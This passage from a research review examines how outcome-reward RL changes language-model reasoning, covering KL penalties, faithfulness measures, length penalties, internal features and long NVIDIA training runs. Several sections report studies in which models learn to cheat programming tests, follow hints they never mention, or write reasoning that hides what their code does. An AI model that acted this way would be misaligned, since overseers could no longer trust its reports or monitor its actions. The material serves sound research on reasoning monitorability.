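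Anchoring worked mainly through the failed reasoning rather than the words of the admission. Penalising only the reasoning before the admission roughly halved the spread and reduced accuracy about as much as penalising the whole response. Penalising only the ending, or only 16 tokens around the point where an admission could begin, had no detectable effect, but the penalty may have been too weak because these regions contain so few words.

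Measurements of distance from the starting policy fit this result. In both sizes of Qwen model, more than 90% of the measured drift came before the point where an admission could begin. Total KL would therefore mostly reflect changes in how the model searched for an answer, and could miss a large change in whether it admitted failing. Anchoring cut total drift by about three-quarters in both models and also reduced the spread between runs. Without anchoring, disclosure varied widely among models trained for the same number of steps.

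Pulling policies toward a common reference also works outside language models. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced divergence between independently trained policies by up to two orders of magnitude while keeping performance competitive.

Making runs more alike does not guarantee honest reasoning. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. In all three seeds, a KL penalty made the written reasoning less faithful to what the model then did. The researchers suggest that the penalty pulled the reasoning back toward its original, innocent-looking style while the reward still favoured cheating in the code.

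## Whether answers still depend on the written reasoning

Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a model still relies on its written reasoning, so researchers cut the reasoning short, scramble it or plant a hint, then check whether the answer changes. Training with outcome rewards has made models rely more on their written reasoning for some tasks and less for others. Most of these experiments track models over training steps. Only the work on KL penalties also measures distance from the starting policy, and none of the experiments compares levels of compute.

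### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure causal importance by cutting the chain of thought after each token (a word or word fragment) and making the model answer at once. If the full reasoning has T tokens, and pₖ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k of them, then

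causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities match and at most 0.69 nats.

In the Sydney Opera House example, suppose the reasoning has four steps: the architect's name, his birth year, the opening year and the subtraction. If the probability of answering 55 is 10% after each of the first two steps and 90% after each of the last two, the divergences are 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0. Averaging over steps instead of tokens gives a causal importance of 0.18. If the probability is 90% throughout, causal importance is zero, even if the steps look careful.

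Padding also lowers the score. If the model added four steps to recheck its subtraction, the score would halve to 0.09, even though the answer would depend on the two dates as much as before. A falling score can therefore mean that the model settles on its answer earlier, or just that it writes more afterward.

To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and ask a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that listed 1918 and 1973 without explaining what the years were for would probably score 0, because the verifier would need the question to interpret them. The test is lenient because a capable verifier can fill in missing steps, so a low score is better evidence of vague reasoning than a high score is of complete reasoning.

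### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzles and algorithmic exercises, using GRPO with an outcome reward. A prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but no separate SFT stage had taught the model a form of reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

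Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but the correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17 and could easily be due to chance. Tasks where the starting policy scored higher on either measure also tended to score higher on it at the end of training, with correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

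The most extreme case comes from a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. By the end of training, its reasoning consisted of "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. To check, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the immediate answers were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. Reliance was therefore low mainly where written reasoning brought no extra reward.

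On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, by contrast, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, so the 50-point mark from the puzzle results is not a general threshold. Sufficiency generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, most tasks ended with low scores on both measures.

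The 40-task comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show how the change progressed in between. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples per task with a batch size of 128, but they do not give the number of steps. If the batch size counts questions and the model saw each question once, a run lasted about 156 steps and produced 160,000 rollouts.

### SFT before reinforcement learning

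In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues did track causal importance and sufficiency during training. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 examples of OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning through these tasks, with the final answers left out.

| SFT examples | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
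|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without SFT, causal importance dropped quickly from about 0.1 to 0.05 and then stayed flat. Sufficiency showed the same early fall, from about 0.2. After SFT, both measures rose during reinforcement learning. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples.

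These runs are the most direct evidence on whether outcome rewards erode a model's reliance on a form of reasoning it was taught. The rewards strengthened that reliance, probably because the examples taught the model a method it had rarely found by itself, and using the method then earned more reward. Examples from a much stronger model did no visible harm here, unlike the 72-billion-parameter model's examples in Qian and colleagues' work on search agents.

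The result may not extend to models that already rely heavily on their reasoning, because Yu and colleagues chose tasks with scores near zero, where reliance had little room to fall. They also did not test whether the gains would last through a much longer run.

They also tried adding one of the two measures to the reward in place of SFT:

reward = outcome reward + weight × (sufficiency or causal importance)

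With a weight of 1, rewarding either measure generally raised both. Accuracy rose more slowly at first than in ordinary training but ended at a similar level. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues rescored the models after removing any restatement of the question, and the gains remained.

Reasoning can affect the answer and still be wrong. In one printed example, the model trained to raise causal importance fills two lists with numbers that have no evident source and concludes that a short binary string needs 557 swaps.

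### Reliance at intermediate checkpoints

Outcome rewards look better in a longer run, at least at first sight. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics for 2,000 GRPO steps and tested it on six tasks at four points. They replaced its reasoning with random reasoning to see whether the answer depended on the text. They also kept the reasoning fixed and added a wrong suggestion to the question, to see whether the question could influence the answer directly. They measured each effect as the resulting loss of accuracy divided by the largest possible loss.

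Fu and colleagues call the pattern ideal when random reasoning has a statistically significant effect and the wrong suggestion does not. The averages below come from their figures for the individual tasks:

| GRPO steps | Tasks with the ideal pattern | Average effect of random reasoning | Average effect of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 6 | 61% | 7% |
| 200 | 2 of 6 | 53% | 8% |
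| 1,000 | 3 of 6 | 63% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4 of 6 | 59% | 5% |

The number of ideal tasks rose at every checkpoint, but average reliance on the reasoning did not. Fu and colleagues conclude that training steadily improved the causal structure of the reasoning, but the number of ideal tasks rose largely because wrong suggestions stopped having a significant effect on some tasks. On MATH500, for example, the effect of a wrong suggestion fell from 13% to zero, which moved the task into the ideal group, while the effect of random reasoning fell from 90% to 73%.

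Results on individual tasks also moved back and forth. On addition, the effect of a wrong suggestion was 7% at the start, 58% at step 1,000 and 20% at step 2,000. In a second run, which began from the base model, the number of ideal tasks went from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 2. There was only one run from each starting point, so these swings could reflect the kind of variation between seeds that Feng and colleagues found.

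Training on problems that contain a shortcut produces a clearer decline. In the arithmetic experiments in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), each question included a guess, attributed to a Stanford professor, that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it in its reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%.

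Jia and colleagues then altered the guess in either the question or the written reasoning, and compared how much each change shifted the answer. As training continued, the answer depended more on the question and less on the reasoning. The trend held whether they negated the guess, doubled it or replaced it with a random number.

Reasoning can also come to mention outside influences less often when the training problems contain no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only at test time. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it fell during training. This is compatible with the results of Fu and colleagues, because a model can be harder to mislead overall and still mention hints less often when they do mislead it.

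The model did not have to omit the hint to become more accurate. Jia and colleagues also tested a variant of GRPO in which only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. The model scored as well on mathematics as under ordinary GRPO and followed wrong hints about as often, but the hint's value appeared in around 90% of the responses that followed it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports another difference between answers and reasoning. During GRPO, hallucinations became rarer in the final answers of small reasoning models but more common in their reasoning.

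### Rewards that act on the text

Developers often add rewards that do depend on the reasoning text, for example to keep it short or in one language. In March 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict when such rewards will make the reasoning misleading. They separate the reward for the output, which shapes the computation the model carries out, from the reward for the text, which shapes only what it writes. The effect depends on how the two fit together:

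| Relation between the rewards | Meaning | Example of a text reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well also leads the model to better outputs | A reward for correct reasoning steps |
| Orthogonal | Some text can score well and still describe the computation | A reward for writing in capital letters |
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward favours | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating passes the tests |

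One experiment uses a coin-flip task, in which the model must follow a sequence of flips and give the coin's final state. A model that works this out in writing has to record the state as it goes. A strong length penalty leaves too little room to do that in plain words, so the model uses abbreviations that a reader cannot interpret with confidence. The penalty conflicts with the outcome reward because the shortest text that scores well no longer shows clearly what the model is tracking.

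In both this task and another in which models inserted backdoors into code, monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier attempts to provoke misleading reasoning failed.

The framework assumes that the model's reasoning is informative to begin with and that the task requires it. The second assumption failed in Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments. The reasoning became empty because the model could find the answer without it, even though no reward acted on the reasoning text.

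### KL penalties and unfaithful reasoning

A KL penalty on the whole response is also a reward on the reasoning text. On average, it has the same effect as giving each token a reward of

−β × ln(π / π₀)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the token under the current model and the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. Tokens that the reference policy would rarely have written therefore cost the most.

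This can conflict with the outcome reward, as Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the cheating experiments described earlier. They chose programming problems that the starting model solved less than 2% of the time, told it about weaknesses in the tests and asked it not to exploit them. Models learned to cheat anyway. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it does not match the code, for instance when it describes an honest attempt but the code cheats.

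Besides the three pairs of OLMo runs, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model once with the penalty and once without. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. They suggest that the high rate without the penalty may come from earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems. If so, the model's reasoning still looked like the kind it had been taught, even after its behaviour had changed.

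The penalty can favour cheating that the written reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the starting policy writes about cheating in one response in 1,000 and always cheats after doing so. In the remaining responses, it cheats without mentioning it 1% of the time. A policy that always cheats without mentioning it is then 4.6 nats from the starting policy, with almost all of the distance in the code. A policy that always writes about cheating and then cheats is 6.9 nats away, with all of the distance in the reasoning. Both policies pass the tests, but the one that doesn't mention cheating gets a smaller penalty.

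The order of learning could matter too. Early in this example, writing about cheating reliably leads to cheating, so the outcome reward reinforces it. Once the model cheats regardless of what it writes, writing about cheating earns no extra reward, and the penalty can remove it. UK AISI's researchers propose looking for this sequence in real training data.

Their measurements fit that account. KL on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where they rewarded faithfulness. A small penalty was enough, since with β = 0.02 it made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. A low KL on the reasoning text is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning still matches the model's actions. To detect this kind of drift, a team would at least need to measure the reasoning and the output separately.

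Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning was unfaithful made it almost entirely faithful, in a setup where a successful cheat earned a reward of 4. Neither change stopped the cheating. A stronger KL penalty does not reliably prevent cheating either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), varying the penalty's weight did not reduce reward hacking as scored by a gold-standard judge.

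Unexpectedly, models that cheated openly in their written reasoning went on to misbehave about three times as often in other tests as models that cheated silently. UK AISI's researchers suggest that a model may learn the misbehaviour more deeply when it reasons explicitly about cheating, but they have not established the cause.

All of this depends on cheats that a model can carry out without writing about them. The experiments offered the same three simple cheats on every problem, so they were easy to memorise. If a cheat required real reasoning, the researchers expect that the outcome reward would force the model to describe it despite the penalty. But such simple cheats may not be rare. When the researchers tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on environments with known weaknesses, the models could almost always find the exploit without any written reasoning.

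### Length penalties

Length penalties do not always make reasoning less faithful, even though they hide the working in the coin-flip task. In one set of experiments, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with the reward

accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

where z is how many standard deviations a correct response is above the average length of correct responses to the same question, and σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.8, a very short one earns nearly 1 and a very long one just over 0.6. Wrong responses earn nothing, so the model gains nothing by being brief and wrong.

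The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it openly used the hint as a reason. Faithfulness increased with the penalty's strength and the number of training steps. It also rose roughly in line with how much the penalty had shortened the models' reasoning on a separate mathematics test.

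A simple explanation is that short responses were already more faithful and the penalty made them more common. But for Qwen3-4B under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase in faithfulness remained after the researchers accounted for the change in length, and they found no convincing explanation for this remainder. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, brevity need not conflict with faithfulness here, because admitting to a hint takes only a sentence. That could explain why the penalty didn't reduce faithfulness, but not why faithfulness improved.

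The finding also depends on how the researchers defined faithfulness. An earlier test, which searched for words such as "professor", found that length penalties made reasoning less faithful. Such a search counts a response as faithful if it mentions the professor's guess, even when the response says it will ignore the guess and then chooses the same option. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the measured rates.

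A length penalty also doesn't necessarily remove reasoning that the answer no longer needs. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competitive programming. The model had previously learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output. They define "theater" as all the reasoning after the point where the model could first give the correct answer. To estimate this at scale, they trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model.

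The length penalty shortened the reasoning by about 8% compared with ordinary GRPO, but the share of responses that the classifier flagged rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. This increase is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap and pairwise comparisons by a language model showed almost no difference in padding. Withholding reward from responses with high classifier scores reduced the flagged share to 7.6%. Final accuracy was 18.3% with this filter and 21.4% without it, a difference of about four problems out of 131.

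Shorter reasoning can also change how a model solves a task. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, the model had to count spelling errors in a long text containing one mistake. Before training, it usually checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the length penalty, it sometimes judged whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%.

On a programming task that asked for a complete rewritten file, the model trained with the strongest penalty often left out code that needed no changes. When the researchers moved the code so that the later parts needed editing, the model included them again. A language model that read the trained model's reasoning could not detect the decision to omit code.

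## Which changes come first inside the model

Changes inside a model can appear before its text visibly changes, so several teams have tracked internal activations, weights and word probabilities from one checkpoint to the next. These are all proxies for reasoning structure. Most of the studies track changes over training steps, one measures KL divergence from the starting policy at each position in a response, and none compares levels of compute.

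### Formatting in the first 50 steps

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as arithmetic operators or paragraph breaks, so researchers can label it.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single autoencoder on pooled activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints during GRPO on mathematics, so that the same features could be compared from step 0 to step 600. About 86% of the total growth in feature activity happened in the first 50 training steps. The features that grew most respond to operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between reasoning steps. The features that weakened respond to the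 objects and units in a problem, and to connecting prose.

These features help produce the format. When Du and colleagues added the amplified directions to the starting model's activations, without any training, the share of responses with a valid answer wrapper rose from 9% to 60%. Lenient accuracy, which counts correct answers regardless of format, rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%.

The early change is less surprising given that the reward required a correct answer inside a tag or a box, so the model was partly learning a format. Du and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, so the change could have been sudden or steady within the first interval. The learning rate decayed during the run, which would make later changes smaller. But if the decay followed a cosine curve over all 600 steps, the first 50 steps had only about a sixth of the learning rate summed over the run, far too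 little to account for 86% of the growth.

Du and colleagues then trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the share of responses with a valid wrapper reached 98%. The scores are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 problems and could be partly chance. The baseline is also unclear, because the table pairs the 0.300 with a wrapper rate of 11%, which is close to the original model's rate and far below the 53% measured after the first run.

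If formatting generally settles this early, a study that takes its first measurement at step 100 or 200 will mostly record a plateau and may report that the form is stable. The comparison has to include the starting policy and several checkpoints from the first few dozen steps.

Reasoning form does not always settle early. Qwen's switch from Korean to English on easy problems came mostly after step 1,000. In one heavily trained run, Du and colleagues saw responses to the training problems shrink from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a tagged answer, while responses to other problems kept their normal length. Checking reasoning form only on held-out problems would have missed this loss.

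### One main direction of weight change

The weights of a model are stored in matrices. If ΔW is the difference between a matrix before and after training, it can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest term first. Each term responds to one pattern in its input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u. To find out how much the first term matters, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* scales it up to the size of the whole change, adds it to the starting model and discards the rest. The table gives the resulting accuracy on MATH-500 as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and on-policy distillation trains a model on its own responses with a stronger model's guidance.

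| Training method | Accuracy with the first term only | First term's share of the change, by size |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 100% | 19.3% |
| DPO | 62% | 11.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 56% | 10.5% |
| SFT | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Distillation from fixed examples | 1.5% | 12.6% |

In reinforcement learning, about four-fifths of the weight change, measured by size, has little effect on accuracy. It could still affect the form of the reasoning, which this test does not measure. A printed geometry solution suggests that the first term accounts for at least some of the change in form. The starting model begins "To solve the problem", while both the fully trained model and the model with only the first term begin "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me".

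Wang, Liu and colleagues also found straight-line trends in the weights, similar to those in word probabilities described earlier. Over 70% of individual weights fitted a straight line with R² above 0.7, and typical values were near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for SFT. A random walk with no preferred direction gives an average R² of about 0.44, which is well below 0.8 but close to the SFT figure, so the SFT figure is no evidence of a trend.

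They argue that this happens because outcome rewards are a very noisy signal, so only patterns shared by many correct responses remain after averaging. Adding noise to SFT did make its path straighter, raising the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. They also prove that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, GRPO's updates stay near one fixed direction, set by the starting policy's own correct responses. This would mean that a habit more common in correct responses than in wrong ones is pushed in the same direction from the first step onward.

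### Forecasting later checkpoints

A steady direction should make later checkpoints predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports an average R² of 0.914 for the first term, but this figure relates the term's direction to the model's accuracy, not to the step number. It is also weak evidence because the fitting method picks the combination of vector entries that best tracks accuracy. With thousands of entries and far fewer checkpoints, even random vectors would give an R² close to 1.

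The forecasts themselves are a better test. The paper extrapolates from checkpoints in the first 40% of training and scores the predicted model on six benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Accuracy at 40% of training | Extrapolated | Fully trained | Share of the remaining gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 47% |

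The paper's main result is that the forecasts keep more than 96% of final performance. But the models had already reached 87% to 91% of it without any extrapolation, so the last column is more informative. The method also aims for a target accuracy rather than a future step, so it predicts where the weights are heading but not when they will get there.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) predicts a model's weights at a given later step. For each weight matrix, it finds the direction that best describes the checkpoints so far, fits a line to the distance travelled along it, and extends that line. When Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the path between steps 0 and 300 in a straight line, accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked at a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated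 ones, 180 real steps matched the accuracy of 1,100 steps of ordinary training.

The clearest result against linearity comes from Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. In four models, they fitted lines to the first term's path over 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, so the line was less accurate than the average of the five later values. Using a predictor that allows for curves, they cut training time by about 37.5%.

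This result and the high R² values can both be right, because a weight can change smoothly yet slow down enough to make a forecast from early checkpoints wrong. Suppose a weight grows by 1 unit per checkpoint for ten checkpoints and by half a unit for the next five. A line fitted to all 15 points has an R² of 0.98. A line fitted to the first ten predicts the last five with an R² of −4.5, because it keeps rising by 1 unit per checkpoint.

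### Divergence at the opening tokens

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* also examines where in the response the change occurs. It computes the base model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on reasoning written before and after training. Perplexity barely changed after reinforcement learning but rose markedly after distillation and SFT. The tokens that the base model would not have chosen were often openers such as "Alright", or turning points such as "But" and "Wait". When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens written by a model with only the first term of the update, its accuracy came close to that of the fully updated model.

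In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 300 steps of 512 rollouts, without a KL penalty. They then gave the base and trained models identical text and compared their predictions for each next token. KL divergence was highest at the first two tokens and fell sharply afterward.

For Olmo, the favoured opening is a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Training raised its probability from 14% to 65%. Supplying the same opening to the base model, with no training at all, raised its score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. In another test, Wang, Dravid and colleagues had one model write the opening and another continue, switching two tokens after the first blank line:

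| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The opening accounts for the whole gain here and also changes the form of the rest of the response. Phrases that check earlier work appeared in 97% of the base model's responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". If the 5% rate held for all openings other than "Okay", the rise in "Okay" openings from 14% to 65% would increase the share of responses with such phrases from about 18% to 65%, even if the model continued each opening exactly as before.

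The trained weights also support this. In one of Olmo's final matrices, the two largest terms of the change make up 56% of its squared size, and they favour "Okay" and paragraph breaks over openers such as "The".

These models had no SFT stage, so the result is limited evidence about a form taught by SFT. In two released, further-trained Olmo models, supplying the opening changed accuracy by +1.6 points in one and −0.1 in the other. A model that has already learned a good opening has little to gain from changing it, so reinforcement learning may change other parts of its response. The effect also depends on the model, and none of the openings tried on Llama-3.1-8B worked.

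### What an average over tokens hides

Suppose the trained and starting models differ by 0.5 nats at ten tokens of a 1,000-token response and by 0.001 nats at each of the other 990. The total difference is 10 × 0.5 + 990 × 0.001, or about 6 nats, and the average is about 0.006 nats per token. A response of the same length with a difference of 0.006 nats at every token would have about the same total and average, even though its changes might just be slight shifts in phrasing.

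Half a nat at one token can be a large change. It is roughly the change from raising the probability of one option, such as starting with a plan, from 50% to 95%. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds only 0.0005 nats to the per-token average, which nobody would notice on a training chart.

Perplexity dilutes changes in the same way. If the spread of the model's choices stays the same, an extra 0.006 nats per token raises perplexity by only 0.6%. The small change in perplexity after reinforcement learning can therefore accompany a considerable change in form. Wang, Dravid and colleagues produced a similar case by editing a single matrix in Olmo until the model usually wrote the favoured opening. Accuracy rose almost as much as when they supplied the opening, while perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 12.890 to 12.895.

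Plotting KL by position reveals a change at the opening because every response starts at the same position. A change that comes at a different point in each response, such as a "Wait" after a mistake or a skipped third step in a plan, gets spread across hundreds of positions, so low KL values later in the response do not rule out such changes. To find them, a team would have to align responses by structure or look at the largest KL values within each response.

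### Smooth weights and sudden changes in text

A model's text can change suddenly even when its weights change smoothly, as in the two-option model of language switching. The coming change may be detectable in word probabilities before it appears in samples.

For example, suppose a rival opening trails the taught one by 4 in the model's scores at step 0 and by 3 at step 100. Its probability has risen from 1.8% to 4.7%, which a reader of a few dozen samples could easily miss. If the trend continues, the two openings become equally likely at step 400, and the rival reaches 95% by step 700. But a slope 20% steeper would move the crossing to step 333, a slope 20% shallower would move it to step 500, and the bends that Chen and colleagues found could move it further.

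This kind of warning requires knowing which words to track. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured probabilities on reasoning that the base model wrote before training, so their trends show whether its old phrasings became more or less likely. A form of reasoning absent from those texts would not appear in the measurements, even if it steadily became more common.

Some changes may also be unpredictable from the weights. Feng and colleagues continued ten runs from a single checkpoint, and the runs ended with very different rates of admitting failure. Extrapolating from the weights up to that checkpoint would have given all ten runs the same forecast, which would have been badly wrong for many of them. Extrapolation is more promising for changes that the reward keeps pushing in one direction, such as a required format or an opening that leads to more correct answers.

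## Training for thousands of steps with a moving reference policy

Most of the runs described so far lasted a few hundred steps. NVIDIA has published detailed accounts of much longer training on a small model that had already learned its reasoning from examples. The team repeatedly intervened to fix problems. It also kept replacing the reference policy, so its KL values don't measure how far the model ended up from where it began. The team did not measure reasoning structure directly, so the evidence comes from benchmark scores, response length, entropy and the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts, mostly tracked over training steps.

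### Eight runs and their repairs

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's team started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training used GRPO with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001) and took place in eight consecutive runs.

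| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started without instruction-following tasks, with an 8,000-token limit | Responses shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; scores fell late in the run |
| 2 | Hard reset, otherwise the same setup | Scores improved again while length stayed stable |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Length suddenly jumped as the model repeated answers without ending |
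| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that did not end properly | Length fell modestly; scores later levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Doubled rollouts per prompt to 32, with two hard resets | Length and scores rose again |
| 8 | Raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, returned to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

A hard reset makes a recent copy of the model the new reference policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past updates. When the team extended Run 1 without changes, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. At other points, scores stopped improving while KL divergence from the reference spiked. The team responded to both with hard resets. Run 2 is the clearest evidence that a reset helps, because nothing else in the setup changed.

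The looping in Run 3 is the clearest change in the form of the responses. It began abruptly after a change in the training data, so the number of steps may not have been the cause. The fix also added a reward for one surface feature, a proper ending, so the later runs can't show whether the model would have kept that feature without the reward.

By the end of training, the model followed instructions better than the starting policy. *Scaling Up RL* reports the gain on the IFEval benchmark as 18.1% in its summary and 22.0% in its results. Either figure is evidence against the idea that long reinforcement learning erodes a model's abilities in general. However, the team had rewarded instruction following since Run 3, on tasks similar to the benchmark's, and had checked only the text after the reasoning. The gain is therefore weak evidence about unrewarded habits.

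Some drift was useful. The starting policy put its puzzle answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, even when the prompt asked for answer tags, so it did badly on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles that the trained model solved with high accuracy. Part of the 54.8% gain on logic puzzles therefore came from a change in answer format.

The eight runs do not show what would have happened without intervention, because the researchers monitored scores, length, entropy and KL, and stepped in when one of them looked wrong. They would not have noticed a change in reasoning that affected none of these measures.

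*Scaling Up RL* also describes stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps". These steps can't be rounds of sampling, because 16,000 GPU-hours on the team's 32 GPUs is about three weeks, which would leave only nine seconds for each of 200,000 steps. NVIDIA later reported 2,000 steps for what appears to be the same model.

### Falling entropy

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, only delayed the early fall in entropy. Three other measures slowed it: the KL penalty, a bonus that switches on when entropy drops below a target, and a looser upper limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. NVIDIA's team combined the KL penalty with the looser upper limit. A tighter lower limit on updates also raised entropy but gave worse results.

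In a rare comparison of steps with compute, Khatri and colleagues tracked entropy in two runs that used 768 and 2,048 rollouts per step. The two entropy curves were nearly identical at any given step, although the larger-batch run had consumed about 2.7 times as many rollouts by then. In this pair of runs, entropy followed the number of updates rather than the amount of data or compute. Despite the similar entropy, the larger-batch run performed much better on other benchmarks.

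### Why resets hide distance

As a model moves away from a fixed reference policy, the KL penalty grows and can begin to dominate training. Resetting the reference brings the penalty back to zero and lets the model keep learning. In August 2025, Hu, Liu and colleagues announced ProRL v2, which made these resets routine. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the reference changes every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if KL spikes or scores stall. Unlike the earlier hard resets, these keep the optimiser state.

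*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, dividing R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps into 26 stages. A low KL divergence from the reference at step 10,000 would therefore show only that the model had changed little since the last replacement.

A simple case shows how much distance this can hide. Suppose a model's output is a point drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) in many dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and training only shifts the centre. If the centre moves by a distance s, then

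KL = s² / (2σ²)

A stage that ends at 0.1 nats has moved the centre by about 0.45σ. Over eight such stages, the logged KL divergence never exceeds 0.1 nats, but the divergence from the starting policy depends on the direction of each stage. If all eight move in the same direction, the centre ends up eight times as far away, and the divergence is 64 × 0.1, or 6.4 nats. If they move at right angles to one another, the squared distances add up, and the divergence is 0.8 nats.

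| Direction of the stages | KL from the start after 8 stages | After 26 stages |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.4 nats | 67.6 nats |
| All independent | 0.8 nats | 2.6 nats |
| Every second stage undoes the one before | 0 nats | 0 nats |

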